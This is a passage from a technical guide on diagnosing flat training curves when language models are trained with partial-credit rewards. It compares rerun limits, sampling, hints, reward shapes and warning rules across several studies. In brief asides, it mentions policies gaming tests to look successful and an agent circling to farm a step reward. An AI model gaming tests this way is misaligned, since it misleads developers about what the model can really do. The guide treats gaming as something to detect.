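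For agents, splitting trajectory length into turns and tokens per turn helps show where the growth comes from. In a successful run by Du and colleagues, average length doubled from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens. Turns rose by 78% and tokens per turn by only 17%, and the agent more often reread files it had edited. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, rose from 64.0% to a peak of 70.4%. But the extra length did not always help, as the share of validation attempts that used up their budget repeating themselves also rose, from 1.6% to 5.4%.

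### Rerunning checkpoints with a larger limit

Rerunning the starting model and several saved checkpoints on the same held-out problems, with a limit perhaps four times as large, can show whether the training limit is hiding full solutions. One set of long rollouts is enough to compare full-solution rates at both limits, because any rollout longer than the training limit counts as truncated at the training limit. Using the same rollouts also removes most of the sampling noise from the comparison.

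| Result at the larger limit | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Many more full solutions, little truncation | The training limit was hiding ability |
| Same full-solution rate, little truncation at either limit | The limit is not the problem; the policy has settled, or the problem is out of reach |
| Rollouts fill the larger limit too | The policy has lost the ability to stop, or is searching without success |
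| The rate falls from one checkpoint to the next while the training curve rises | The policy is giving up long solutions for short ones |

Some rollouts fill any limit. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) evaluated several trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with limits of 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. One version used every available token on every problem at both limits. At the larger limit, every trained version scored below the untrained model on all five maths benchmarks.

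*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives an example of the last row. In a run with a 1,024-token limit, a learned model scored the rollouts in place of a checker. The solve rate in training rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, which would have looked like steady progress on its own, but the solve rate on validation problems with a 12,288-token limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

In Gupta's rerun, doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens lowered pass@1 from 56.3% to 47.7%. A larger limit shouldn't lower the score, because a rollout that finishes correctly within 1,024 tokens would finish the same way under either limit. The drop is also too large to be chance, since the standard error is below 1 point with 3,200 rollouts per evaluation. Gupta suggests that the extra reasoning leads to wrong answers, but that would only replace missing answers with wrong ones, which wouldn't lower pass@1. Something else in the evaluation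 probably changed. For example, some rollouts may have continued after a correct answer, and the scorer may have read a later one.

Gupta also concludes that the unfinished rollouts stopped near the length the model had trained with. But they averaged 1,890 tokens, which is much closer to the new limit, so most were probably still searching. Firmer evidence comes from 11 puzzles that no version of the model had solved in 320 tries. None was solved with the larger limit either, in 64 tries each. The true success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 4.6%, but a short limit is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

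If a rerun with a larger token limit shows no gain, that doesn't fully rule out the limit as a cause of the plateau. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained models with a limit of 8,000 tokens and found that, when hard problems caused many truncations, the models learned to treat the limit as fixed and gained less from a larger one later. Including the starting model in the rerun helps detect this. If it gains from the larger limit and the trained checkpoints don't, training under the original limit probably taught the policy to stop early.

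When a rerun would take too much compute, the log can still bound the full-solution rate without a limit. If $F$ is the logged rate and $t$ is the truncated share, the rate without a limit lies between $F$ and $F + t$. With $F$ at 3%, the upper bound is 5% if $t$ is 2% and 43% if $t$ is 40%. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) used this kind of bound to compare two training methods. On its main test set, reinforcement learning stayed ahead by 6.0 to 7.8 points even when all its truncated answers were counted as wrong and all of the other method's as correct. On unfamiliar problems, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of its answers, and the paper draws no conclusion from them.

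### Length in runs with partial credit

Length by itself is weak evidence of settling, because each of the patterns above has several possible causes and settling doesn't always shorten rollouts much. A reasoning model can think for thousands of tokens and then write a safe program of 20 lines, so program length should be plotted separately from reasoning length.

Few experiments with partial credit report trajectory length. The controlled comparison by Li and colleagues reports pass@k but not trajectory lengths or the share of trajectories truncated. *ProCredit* (2026) reports turn counts for agents that earn credit for each check they pass. When rewards lost 5% of their value with every turn of delay, the agents used fewer turns, and success fell mainly on medium and hard tasks, since easy tasks already took few turns. At that discount, 14 extra turns roughly halve the final reward's value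 at the first turn, which gives an agent a reason to stop early that is unrelated to safe answers. Anyone using a discount should rule out this effect before attributing a falling turn count to partial credit.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, contains the experiment closest to this question. The team trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps on coding problems, once with an all-or-nothing reward and once with the fraction of tests passed. With the partial reward, they discarded a third as much data, but rollouts grew more slowly and the LiveCodeBench score was 2% lower. A drift toward safer, simpler programs would slow rollout growth. The slower growth could also fully explain the lower score, because the team found in a separate analysis that reward rose with the logarithm of output length. Training was short and never reached a plateau, and the report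 doesn't split length by outcome, so we can't tell whether the policy made fewer full attempts or reasoned less before each one.

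## Testing whether a full solution is within the policy's reach

Logged statistics don't show whether a policy on a plateau could have solved the problem. Developers have to test this, for example by sampling many more rollouts or changing the reward, then checking whether full solutions appear. A full solution that isn't explained by faulty tests or gaming shows that the model can solve the problem with that method. Finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a longer run or a different method might still succeed.

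The diagnosis also depends on how the model reaches a full solution. If the base model solves a problem without help but the trained policy doesn't, the policy has lost that ability, and a different reward may restore it. If the model succeeds only after training on hints or easier problems, the problem was out of reach under the original training, and the new training is the remedy.

### Two puzzle families that looked alike

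The robot puzzles from Sun and colleagues are part of the DELTA benchmark. Two of its families, HAS and PREPEND, show how hard it is to judge a plateau by eye. The team tried three kinds of training on HAS but reports only one on PREPEND, which is harder.

| Training | HAS | PREPEND |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing reward from the start | Stayed flat | Not reported |
| Fraction of tests passed | Levelled off after about 100 steps, under 0.01% full solutions | Rose a little and levelled off, no full solutions |
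| Fraction of tests passed, then all-or-nothing | Under 1% for about 450 steps, then nearly 100% | Not reported |

Sun and colleagues present PREPEND as evidence that a warm-up on partial credit can't make every family solvable. But the published PREPEND runs leave out the switch to the all-or-nothing reward, which is the step that solved HAS. After the warm-up alone, HAS also looked unsolvable. PREPEND is probably out of reach for this model, but confirming that would require a run that includes the switch.

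The two families may differ only in whether the full-solution rate was tiny or zero. Each training step used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. At a rate of 0.01%, a full solution appears about once every 13 steps, which is too rare to see on an ordinary chart but may be enough for the switch to work. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a group of 16 with one success gives the successful rollout a GRPO advantage of +3.87 and each failure −0.26. If the true rate is zero, no group produces such an update. The team's settings include no penalty for drifting from the base model, so nothing changes the policy apart from leftover momentum in the optimiser.

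The rate of full solutions after the switch helps decide whether to stop the run. Plotting this rate at each step on a logarithmic scale makes a climb from 0.01% to 1% as visible as one from 1% to 100%. If successes appear and become more frequent, the run is worth continuing. If 100 steps (76,800 rollouts) produce none, the average rate is probably below 0.004% by the rule of three. Continuing the run then amounts to sampling from a fixed policy while using the compute needed to train it.

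Sun and colleagues needed about three days on 16 H100 chips for 1,000 steps, so the flat stretch on HAS alone took about 32 hours. They shortened it by saving successful rollouts and putting up to three of them back into the group when the same puzzle came up again, but the run then converged more slowly.

Similar jumps occurred in other experiments. A 14-billion-parameter model from a different developer also improved abruptly on HAS. On programs that simulate bouncing balls, the 4-billion-parameter model, trained throughout with an all-or-nothing reward, jumped to solving about 70% of its training problems near step 200. On a third puzzle family, REGEX, training eventually collapsed after the jump, so saving checkpoints often is wise. The published settings list one random seed, so it is unclear how much the 450-step wait would vary between runs.

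### How long a flat curve can last

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse delayed breakthroughs mathematically. Their simplified model has to apply $L$ operations in the right order and earns 1 only if the final result is right. It can already perform each operation, and training has to teach it which one comes next. If $\Delta$ is roughly the chance of getting one step right, the success rate is about $\Delta^L$, plus a small allowance for lucky guesses. For a problem with 45 steps, that gives:

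| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of a full solution |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 64% |

The model's per-step success rate can improve a great deal while its full-solution rate stays under 1%. A problem's contribution to the update is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the per-step success rate and $L$ is the number of steps, so the model learns almost nothing from long problems until it is already reliable at each step. Until then, it learns mainly from the shorter problems in the training mix.

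Their theorem covers a mix in which each difficulty level is much longer than the one before. They call a level visible once its success rate reaches 1% and mastered at 99%. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the flat stretch between mastering one level and seeing the next, and the rise that follows it, last

$$T_{\text{flat}} \approx \frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,d^{\,C-1}, \qquad T_{\text{rise}} \lesssim \frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,L_{\text{next}}$$

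Here $\eta$ is the step size, $L_{\max}$ the length of the longest problem, $L_{\text{next}}$ the length of the next level, $d$ the number of possible states, and $C$ a constant that depends on the model's pretrained part. With $d = 100$, $C = 3$ and a next level of 20 steps, the flat stretch lasts about 500 times as long as the rise. A second theorem shows that the flat stretch is far shorter when the levels increase gradually.

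Nobody knows $d$ or $C$ for a real language model, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many steps to wait. It also assumes exact gradients, an all-or-nothing reward, and problems that differ only in length, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a major limitation. It doesn't directly cover HAS, where early learning came from partial credit. Still, it gives a reason not to treat a long flat stretch as proof that no rise will come.

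Their experiments with real models show that when a curve is still flat after 1,000 steps, it is unclear whether more training would help. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to multiply numbers of a fixed length. With 3 or 4 digits, its accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps, but with 5 digits it stayed at zero for the whole run. A 4-billion-parameter model learned 5-digit multiplication without trouble. When the training mix contained several lengths with small gaps between them, the model learned one length after another. With wide gaps, accuracy on the longest stayed at zero until the end.

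The tests below are roughly in order of cost.

### Sampling the base model and earlier checkpoints

The simplest test is to sample the base model and several saved checkpoints many times on the plateau problems. If the true success rate is 0.01%, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 30,000 rollouts, by the rule of three. The training log is worth searching first because it already holds hundreds of rollouts per step. If it contains even one genuine full solution to a problem, the policy could solve that problem at that point in training.

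A moderate number of failures does not prove that a problem is out of reach. Qu and colleagues built their set of hard maths problems from those that the base model failed 128 times out of 128. When they tested the same model on this set again, it had a pass@1 of 0.57% and a pass@16 of 7.42%. If every problem had a true success rate of 0.57%, pass@16 would be about 8.7%, which is close to the measured value, so the successes seem to be spread over many problems. Ordinary training on this set with an all-or-nothing reward then raised pass@1 to 13.55%.

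The sample size and the length limit can change the result a lot. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that a base model solved 24% of a hard training set within 64 samples and 44% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and that the share was still rising. This test should include a rerun with a larger length limit, as described in the previous section.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) defines a question as accessible if the chance of a verified solution exceeds a chosen threshold, and compares which questions each model solves at least once under the same sampling budget and settings. For a plateau, this comparison sorts the results into four cases.

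| Base model | Plateau checkpoint | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Solves it | Solves it | Within reach, though perhaps rarely solved |
| Solves it | Never solves it | The policy has moved away from a solution it could find |
| Never solves it | Solves it | Training has brought the solution within reach |
| Never solves it | Never solves it | Still open |

Either of the middle cases can happen by chance, so problems that seem to have been lost need a second round of sampling from both models.

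Extrapolation can't replace the extra samples. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that counts from $n$ rollouts per problem determine only $n$ moments of the distribution of difficulty across problems. Even with unlimited problems, these counts don't determine pass@k for $k$ larger than $n$ without further assumptions. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* checks its forecasts against 10,000 samples per problem, which is feasible for a few dozen plateau problems.

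The base model's success rate on a task also doesn't determine whether training will raise that rate. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) tracked each task's reward over 20 passes through the training data and sorted the tasks by the shape of the curve. Some curves rose steadily, some stayed near the floor, and some declined. The pattern held across separate training runs on similar data. On a plateau, the same plot should use the full-solution rate instead of the reward. Problems whose rate started above zero and then declined are the best candidates for a settled policy.

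### Scoring a known solution

If a reference solution exists, its log-probability can change long before the policy writes a full solution of its own. The training code feeds the solution to each checkpoint and records the probability that the checkpoint gives to each correct next token. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the solution's log-probability. This takes one pass through the model per solution, so it takes less compute than sampling.

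For a particular written solution, only the change in its probability between checkpoints is informative. Any specific text of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, even if the policy easily solves the problem in other words. But small changes per token add up. A rise of 0.01 nats in average log-probability per token makes a 300-token solution about 20 times as likely.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) shows why it helps to score the beginning of a solution separately. It compared checkpoints from steps 25 and 450 of one run on 232 valid, solver-constructed solutions to arithmetic problems. Up to the first arithmetic operator, the average log-probability per token fell by 8.08, making each token about 3,200 times less likely. After that point it fell by only 0.71, which roughly halved the probability of each token. The later policy had almost stopped beginning these solutions,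 but it could still continue them fairly well. If the opening is 3 tokens out of 300, the average over the whole text falls by only 0.78, which hides the large drop at the start.

On a partial-credit plateau, a full solution that scores low only in its opening would suggest that the policy has stopped choosing the full approach but can still carry it out. A low score throughout would suggest that it can't. For the maths model that Clay and colleagues trained away from the right answer, the low score would probably appear at the last number, after reasoning that still scored well.

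In the same comparison, the model's pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9% while those solutions became less likely, because it had concentrated on other solutions. Its pass@256 fell from 75.0% to 62.1%. A falling score for one reference can therefore mean that the policy has found a different way to solve the problem. Scoring several solutions that use different methods reduces the risk of misreading the drop, and a full solution that the base model wrote is a better reference than one in a human style that the model would never produce.

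Short decisions are easier to score exactly than long solutions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gave an agent in a game a fixed opening in which one tool had failed up to three times, then calculated the probability that the agent would switch to the other tool. It used the same 100 situations for the base model and its trained versions. It counted a rule as learned only if this probability rose by more than 0.05 with a 95% confidence interval above zero, and a run as taking off if it learned more than half of nine rules. For agents on a plateau, the equivalent might be the decision whether to open the file that needs the difficult change. Setting the threshold before the run prevents a small fluctuation from being mistaken for the start of a breakthrough.

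### The one-step gradient probe

Scoring shows whether a solution has become more likely, while a gradient probe shows whether the current reward is pushing toward it. The one-update experiment by Li and colleagues, described in the section on pass@k, is such a probe. The update and the resulting change in log-probability of the correct program $y_{\text{full}}$ are:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i), \qquad \Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}})$$

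For a small step, $\Delta$ is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\big(g_i \cdot g_{\text{full}}\big)$$

where $g_i$ and $g_{\text{full}}$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of rollout $i$ and the correct program. The probe is positive if the rollouts that the reward favours would move the parameters in the same direction as the correct program, and negative if the disfavoured rollouts would.

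In their groups without a full solution, $\Delta$ stayed near zero with partial credit and became clearly positive once they added a rewritten version of the correct program. The added program closely resembles the scored one, so some of the gain comes from that similarity. The policy's own first success might move the reference much less if it used a different method.

A value near zero means that partial credit isn't currently leading toward that solution, but the solution may still be within reach. On HAS, for example, the partial reward seems to have prepared the policy for the breakthrough, even though it produced almost no full solutions. One explanation is that the probe measures one update on one problem, whereas the 742 HAS training puzzles share a strategy, so small effects from many puzzles can add up.

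*What Outcome RL Buys* supports the idea that only shared skills add up in this way. In its maths runs, learning to finish an answer carried over from problem to problem because every prompt requires a finished answer, but it detected no carry-over for knowledge specific to one problem. A useful extension of the probe is therefore to apply the update from one problem and score the known solution of another. If the score rises across the family, the policy is probably learning something general from partial credit.

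### Hints and partial solutions

A hint shows whether the policy can finish a solution that it can't start. Qu and colleagues cut a written reference solution at several evenly spaced points and give the base model the problem with each opening portion. They then keep the shortest portion that leads to at least one success. Its length is a rough measure of how far out of reach the problem is. If the first few lines are enough, the policy probably lacks only the idea for the approach. If the model needs most of the solution, success shows little because the hint left few steps to complete.

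Solving a problem with a hint doesn't show that the policy could have solved it alone, so the team then trained on an equal mixture of hinted and unhinted versions and measured the results without hints.

| Training data | Pass@1, hard problems | Pass@16, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% |
| Hard problems | 13.55% | 32.89% |
| Hard problems, with and without hints | 15.50% | 42.53% |
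| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.24% | 25.12% |
| Hard problems, with and without hints, and 1,000 easy ones | 13.98% | 36.42% |

Hints added nearly 10 points to pass@16, so some of these problems were within reach of the model but not of ordinary training. Fine-tuning the model directly on the full written solutions did worse, with a pass@1 of only 2.00%.

*QuestA* (2025), which also trains with partial solutions, proves a result for all-or-nothing rewards that explains why hints can help. If the chance of writing a full solution is below $\delta$ for every question, then with about $1/\delta$ samples there is a constant probability that training never updates the model. For example, a model with a success rate of $\delta$ has a 37% chance of failing on all $1/\delta$ attempts. A hint that raises the rate from 0.01% to 1% reduces the number of rollouts needed from tens of thousands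 to hundreds.

Scores on the hinted problems can be misleading. In one experiment, Qu and colleagues told the model to continue from the hint without repeating or paraphrasing any of it. The model then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them. They think the default instruction works better because the model goes back over the hint and learns to reach similar points unaided. The test should therefore always end by measuring performance without hints.

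What the model learns from a hint may also not transfer to other problems. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, a teacher's worked solution raised the solve rate from 12% to 59% on the problems it covered but didn't help on neighbouring ones. Derivations written with a hint also depended heavily on it, by 400 to 580 units of log-probability. So a hint that works on one problem is good evidence about that problem but only weak evidence about the rest of the set.

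If the policy fails even with a long hint, the likely explanations are missing knowledge, a faulty test, or an instruction the model doesn't follow. Qu and colleagues expect that hints alone won't be enough for some problems because the model lacks the knowledge they require.

### Switching or steepening the reward

Changing the reward tests the settled-policy explanation most directly. The cleanest design starts two runs from the same checkpoint, one keeping partial credit and the other switching to the all-or-nothing reward. If full solutions rise only in the run that switched, partial credit was keeping the policy from producing more of them. HAS shows that the rise can take hundreds of steps. If neither run improves, the count of full solutions after the switch shows whether the policy had any successes to learn from under the all-or-nothing reward.

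The switch can also make no difference on problems where there was no plateau. Li and colleagues got no gain from it on ordinary coding problems, but their policy already solved most of its training problems at least once in 16 tries. Their result is evidence against switching routinely, but it doesn't show that full solutions were out of the policy's reach.

A gentler option keeps the partial reward but makes it steeper, so that a full solution is worth more relative to a partial one. In the ten-test example, a safe program passes 6 tests and a failed attempt passes 2. Raising the fraction of tests passed to a power changes the success rate at which a full attempt pays as well as a safe program:

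| Reward | Safe program | Failed attempt | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction passed | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Fraction squared | 0.36 | 0.04 | 33% |
| Fourth power | 0.13 | 0.002 | 13% |
| Eighth power | 0.017 | almost 0 | 1.7% |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A policy that succeeds on 30% of its full attempts would earn more from the safe program under the squared reward (0.36 against 0.33), but more from full attempts under the fourth power (0.30 against 0.13). So if squaring doesn't help, that shows at most that the success rate is below one third. Trying several powers gives a rough estimate of the rate.

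This arithmetic assumes that the update follows the average reward, as it does with RLOO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the steepening when full attempts are rare. If a group of 16 contains 15 safe programs and one full attempt, the attempt's advantage is +3.87 if it succeeds and −3.87 if it fails, whatever the power. These still cancel on average at a success rate of 50%, so under GRPO a steeper reward can fail on a problem well within reach. Switching to the all-or-nothing reward avoids this problem, because failed attempts then carry no penalty.

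Steeper rewards can work with GRPO when the scores in a group vary more. In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write and revise competition programs. Their reward is $(k/T)^2$, where $T$ is the number of tests and $k$ is the number passed before the first failure. They compared it with an unsquared reward and an all-or-nothing reward on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

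| Reward in training | 167 problems | 175 newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Linear | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| Squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

The squared reward did best, but only by about three or four problems on each set, and Fu and colleagues don't report repeat runs for this comparison. Both partial rewards beat the all-or-nothing one, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. The two studies differ in their training problems, how they count tests, and the prompts that asked the model to revise earlier programs, and any of these could explain the opposite results.

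When the score counts only the tests passed before the first failure, a safe program gets no credit if the hard tests come first and keeps its full partial score if they come last. Putting one hard test near the front is another way to lower the reward for safe programs, but it also removes the signal from an honest attempt that fails that test.

### Adding easier related problems

If no rollout ever succeeds, training on easier problems of the same kind may bring the hard ones within reach. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a graph puzzle. The graph has a central node with several branches. The model gets a list of connections and has to write out the path from the centre to a given end point. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded.

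They first tried three methods meant to help when successes are rare. Two rewarded individual reasoning steps based on how much each step improved the chance of finishing, and the third encouraged at least one success among several attempts. All three stayed at zero, as did ordinary training. The first two methods measure a step's value by running extra rollouts from before and after it, so if all of these fail, every step gets the same value. For one of these two methods, the researchers then estimated the step values with stronger models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. This gave a non-zero signal on 50% to 60% of steps, but the policy's outputs often degenerated into repeated characters. None of these rewards is like a fraction of tests passed, so the failures don't show that test-based partial credit would fail too.

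Adding easier puzzles in equal numbers worked, but only with the right ones:

| Easier puzzles added | Result on the hard puzzles |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Learned |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | Not learned |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | Not learned |
| All three kinds | Learned |

In the two failed mixtures, the average training reward stayed near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. When the easy puzzles had two branches, the model learned to explore only two before answering. When they had paths of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list. Both habits fail on the hard puzzles. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest including every available difficulty level, since it is hard to tell in advance which one will help.

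It may be enough to train on the easier problems alone and then sample the hard ones, which takes less compute than waiting for a mixed run to start solving them. A model trained only on puzzles with 5 branches of 5 nodes solved about 65% of the hard ones.

Adding easy problems can also slow learning on hard ones. Qu and colleagues found that adding 1,000 easy maths problems without hints cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.55% to 2.24%. They reproduced the effect with one easy and one hard problem. An unrelated easy problem substantially slowed learning on the hard one, while an equally easy problem with similar wording slightly sped it up. A flat curve after adding unrelated problems may therefore be caused by the added problems. A control run on the hard problems alone can check for this.

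How closely the problems are related matters at least as much as how difficult they are. Sun and colleagues trained their model on basic robot puzzles, then on one of two about equally difficult intermediate families, REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. The model learned nearly all of HAS after REGEX, which involves matching patterns in the coloured tape, but levelled off at a low solve rate after COMPR, which involves reading the tape as a number. HAS also involves finding a pattern, which probably explains the difference. A developer who had tried only COMPR would have concluded that HAS was out of reach.

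## Combining the signals into a diagnosis

Tests of reach take compute, and a faulty answer checker can make every one of them fail. A diagnosis should therefore start with the checks that cost almost nothing and stop as soon as one of them explains the curves. From first suspicion to verdict, the order is:

1. Check the measurement. Run a trusted solution through the grader, read about 20 failed rollouts beside the tests they failed, and look at the truncated share.
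2. Confirm the plateau. Plot the partial reward and the full-solution rate as separate curves, on fixed held-out problems, for each difficulty band.
3. Split the full-solution rate into the attempt rate and success per attempt, both at the start of the run and now.
4. Compare the run with a control run.
5. Run the cheapest test of reach whose result could change the next decision.

Diagnosis starts with the measurement because a fault there can leave every standard curve looking normal. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes four training problems that loss, reward and benchmark scores did not reveal. In one, GRPO code used the wrong formula for a ratio of token probabilities, yet the loss still fell and the reward still rose. Finding the error required auditing individual tokens or comparing against the correct formula.

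Verma describes a fault that looks almost exactly like a partial-credit plateau. The reward scores format and correctness separately, and the format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. Sometimes the model has learned only the format. In other cases the answers may be correct, but the model writes them in LaTeX and the code that extracts them can only read plain text. The curves look the same in both cases, but reading a few rollouts is enough to tell them apart.

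Verma's index of symptoms lists task reachability as the first check for a flat solve rate with a non-zero reward. Reachability is the more important question, but it is safer to test the grader first, because a grader that rejects correct answers makes every task look unreachable.

Even with a working grader, the reward curve alone is a poor guide to whether a flat stretch will last. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasting methods the first 20% of real training runs and had them predict the rest. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On reinforcement-learning runs, the best curve-fitting method in their main comparison scored 0.13. The best language model, which was also given the run's settings and code, scored 0.43. Another language model scored −0.15 because it tended to predict continued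 improvement.

### Three runs with the same reward curve

Three invented runs on the ten-test problem show what the later steps add. In each run, the average reward rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and then levels off, and a safe program always passes 6 tests.

- Run A is the settled policy from the earlier ten-test example. Its attempt rate falls from 50% to 5%, and one attempt in ten succeeds throughout.
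- Run B is out of reach. Full attempts make up 90% of its rollouts throughout and none succeeds, but the average score of a failed attempt climbs from 0.42 to 0.58.
- Run C is on its way to a breakthrough. It starts exactly like run B, but by the end one attempt in 100 succeeds, and failed attempts average 0.57.

The lengths in the table assume that a safe program takes 1,000 tokens and a full attempt takes 3,000. The last row is a prediction, calculated from the two rewards, for a control run from the same starting point.

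| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
| Average reward without full solutions | 0.41 → 0.58 | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.44 → 0.57 |
| Full-solution rate | 5% → 0.5% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.9% |
| Attempt rate | 50% → 5% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% |
| Success per attempt | 10% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 1% |
| Pass@16 | 56% → 8% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 13% |
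| Average length (tokens) | 2,000 → 1,100 | 2,800 → 2,800 | 2,800 → 2,800 |
| Full-solution rate of a control run | Rises above 5% | Stays near 0% | Stays near 0% |

Runs A and C end with similar full-solution rates, 0.5% and 0.9%, but very different attempt rates, 5% and 90%. Telling the full-solution rates apart reliably would take nearly 7,000 rollouts from each run, and the difference would not reveal the cause of either plateau. Twenty rollouts from each run are enough to tell the attempt rates apart, since A would have about one full attempt and C about 18. Even if a judge model mislabeled 10% of full attempts and 10% of other programs, the measured attempt rates would be 14% for A and 82% for C.

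The 20 rollouts also need a check for gaming, which lowers the attempt rate in the same way.

Runs B and C are much harder to tell apart. They are identical at the start, and at the end C succeeds so rarely that a sample of 128 rollouts would have a 31% chance of containing no successes. With about 330 rollouts, that chance falls to 5%. Run B could also have no successes because it is at an earlier stage of the same path as C.

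The control run is another way to tell A from C. In A, the control ends up ahead because partial credit drew the policy away from solutions it could already find. In C, the control stays near zero and the partial-credit run is ahead, so the partial credit is helping. The comparison should wait until both runs have levelled off, because partial credit can lead early and lose the lead later, as it did for Li and colleagues.

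### Choosing a test that could change the decision

Run A needs no separate test of reach, because its early rollouts already contain full solutions. The first checkpoint is the better place to restart with the all-or-nothing reward, because far more of its groups contain a success. A steeper partial reward is a weaker option. Even the fourth power of the pass fraction has a break-even success rate of 13%, and run A succeeds on 10% of its attempts.

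Run C should continue from its latest checkpoint, since the early ones produced no successes. At some point, though, its reward needs to change from partial credit to all-or-nothing. A full attempt now earns about 0.57 on average and a safe program earns 0.6, so partial credit is pushing the policy slightly toward safe programs, and run C could end up like run A. About 13% of its groups contain a success, which is enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work. Training on the HAS robot puzzles made the same switch at a far lower rate.

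Only run B needs a test. A search of 30,000 rollouts, enough to catch a success rate of 0.01%, takes about as much sampling as 39 training steps in the robot-puzzle setup, far less than hundreds of flat steps would take. If the search finds no successes, the developer can try hints or easier related problems next. If the developer has neither and would drop the problem after a failed search, the search should get a fixed budget, because only a success matters.

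It helps to write down a prediction before the test, with a threshold and a step limit, because otherwise almost any curve can be read as confirmation. Before each comparison, the controller in *FARL* (2026), an automated pipeline for designing reinforcement-learning systems, specifies what changes, what stays fixed, the predicted effect, the random seeds and the training budget. An inconclusive result leads to more training, another seed or a different test. For run A, the prediction might be that the all-or-nothing reward will lift the full-solution rate above 5% within 100 steps of the early checkpoint.

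Verma's attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 software-repair tasks shows how hard it is to diagnose a plateau without these numbers. The first run used an all-or-nothing reward, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens within about 30 steps. After five revisions, a run with extra reward for activity such as running commands and producing code changes stayed stable to step 146. Its average reward was flat at about 0.18, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test.

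Verma concludes that the extra reward encouraged activity without progress, and also that the model was too small for the task under that setup. The figures fit both explanations, but the remedies differ. The first problem calls for a different reward. If the agent can't fix the bugs, it needs easier tasks or a stronger model to learn from. Measuring the attempt rate and running a few hundred rollouts of the untrained model on each task would help to distinguish the two.

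Verma also recommends changing one thing per run so that each effect has a known cause. That is good advice, but the last revision changed the learning-rate schedule, the learning rate, two stabilising terms and the turn limit all at once, so it is unclear which change kept the run stable.

### Turning the signals into automatic rules

Developers who train many models may want software to flag possible plateaus first. An earlier tool for small reinforcement-learning agents, described in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024), checks training logs for symptoms and prints a warning when it finds any. Its developers set the default thresholds by trial and error and checked them with experts.

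Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested rules closer to the signals here. They used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train small agents on grid-world and simulated-robot tasks. The agents were not language models, but a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the code that gave them partial credit. After a trial run, the researchers applied three rules to the average reward and success rate and sent any warning to Haiku, which could revise the reward up to three times.

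| Rule | Condition | Ends of runs A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| High reward, little success | Average reward above 0.5 and success below 0.2 | Warns on all three |
| Reward too weak | Average reward and success both below 0.1 | No warning |
| Learning plateau | Success between 0.1 and 0.7, and up by less than 0.05 after more than 1,000 episodes | No warning |

The first rule targets cases like a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. In a grid world where the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, it walked in circles to collect this reward and succeeded about 5% of the time. The rule would also flag all three invented runs but wouldn't distinguish between them, so it can trigger the ordered checks but can't provide a diagnosis by itself.

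The plateau rule would miss all three because it doesn't apply to success rates below 10%, where most partial-credit plateaus occur. There is also no evidence of how well it works, because it never fired in the default trial runs, which lasted only 500 episodes. A policy that always printed "0" in the Lua experiment by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues would average 0.2, which falls in a gap between the rules, so none would fire.

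The clearest false alarms came from tasks in which a simulated body learns to run or hop. These tasks have no pass or fail, so the code recorded a success rate of 0 even though the average reward was about 2,000. The first rule triggered a warning in every round, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. A grader that rejects every correct program would cause the same false alarm on a coding problem, which is another reason to check the grader first.

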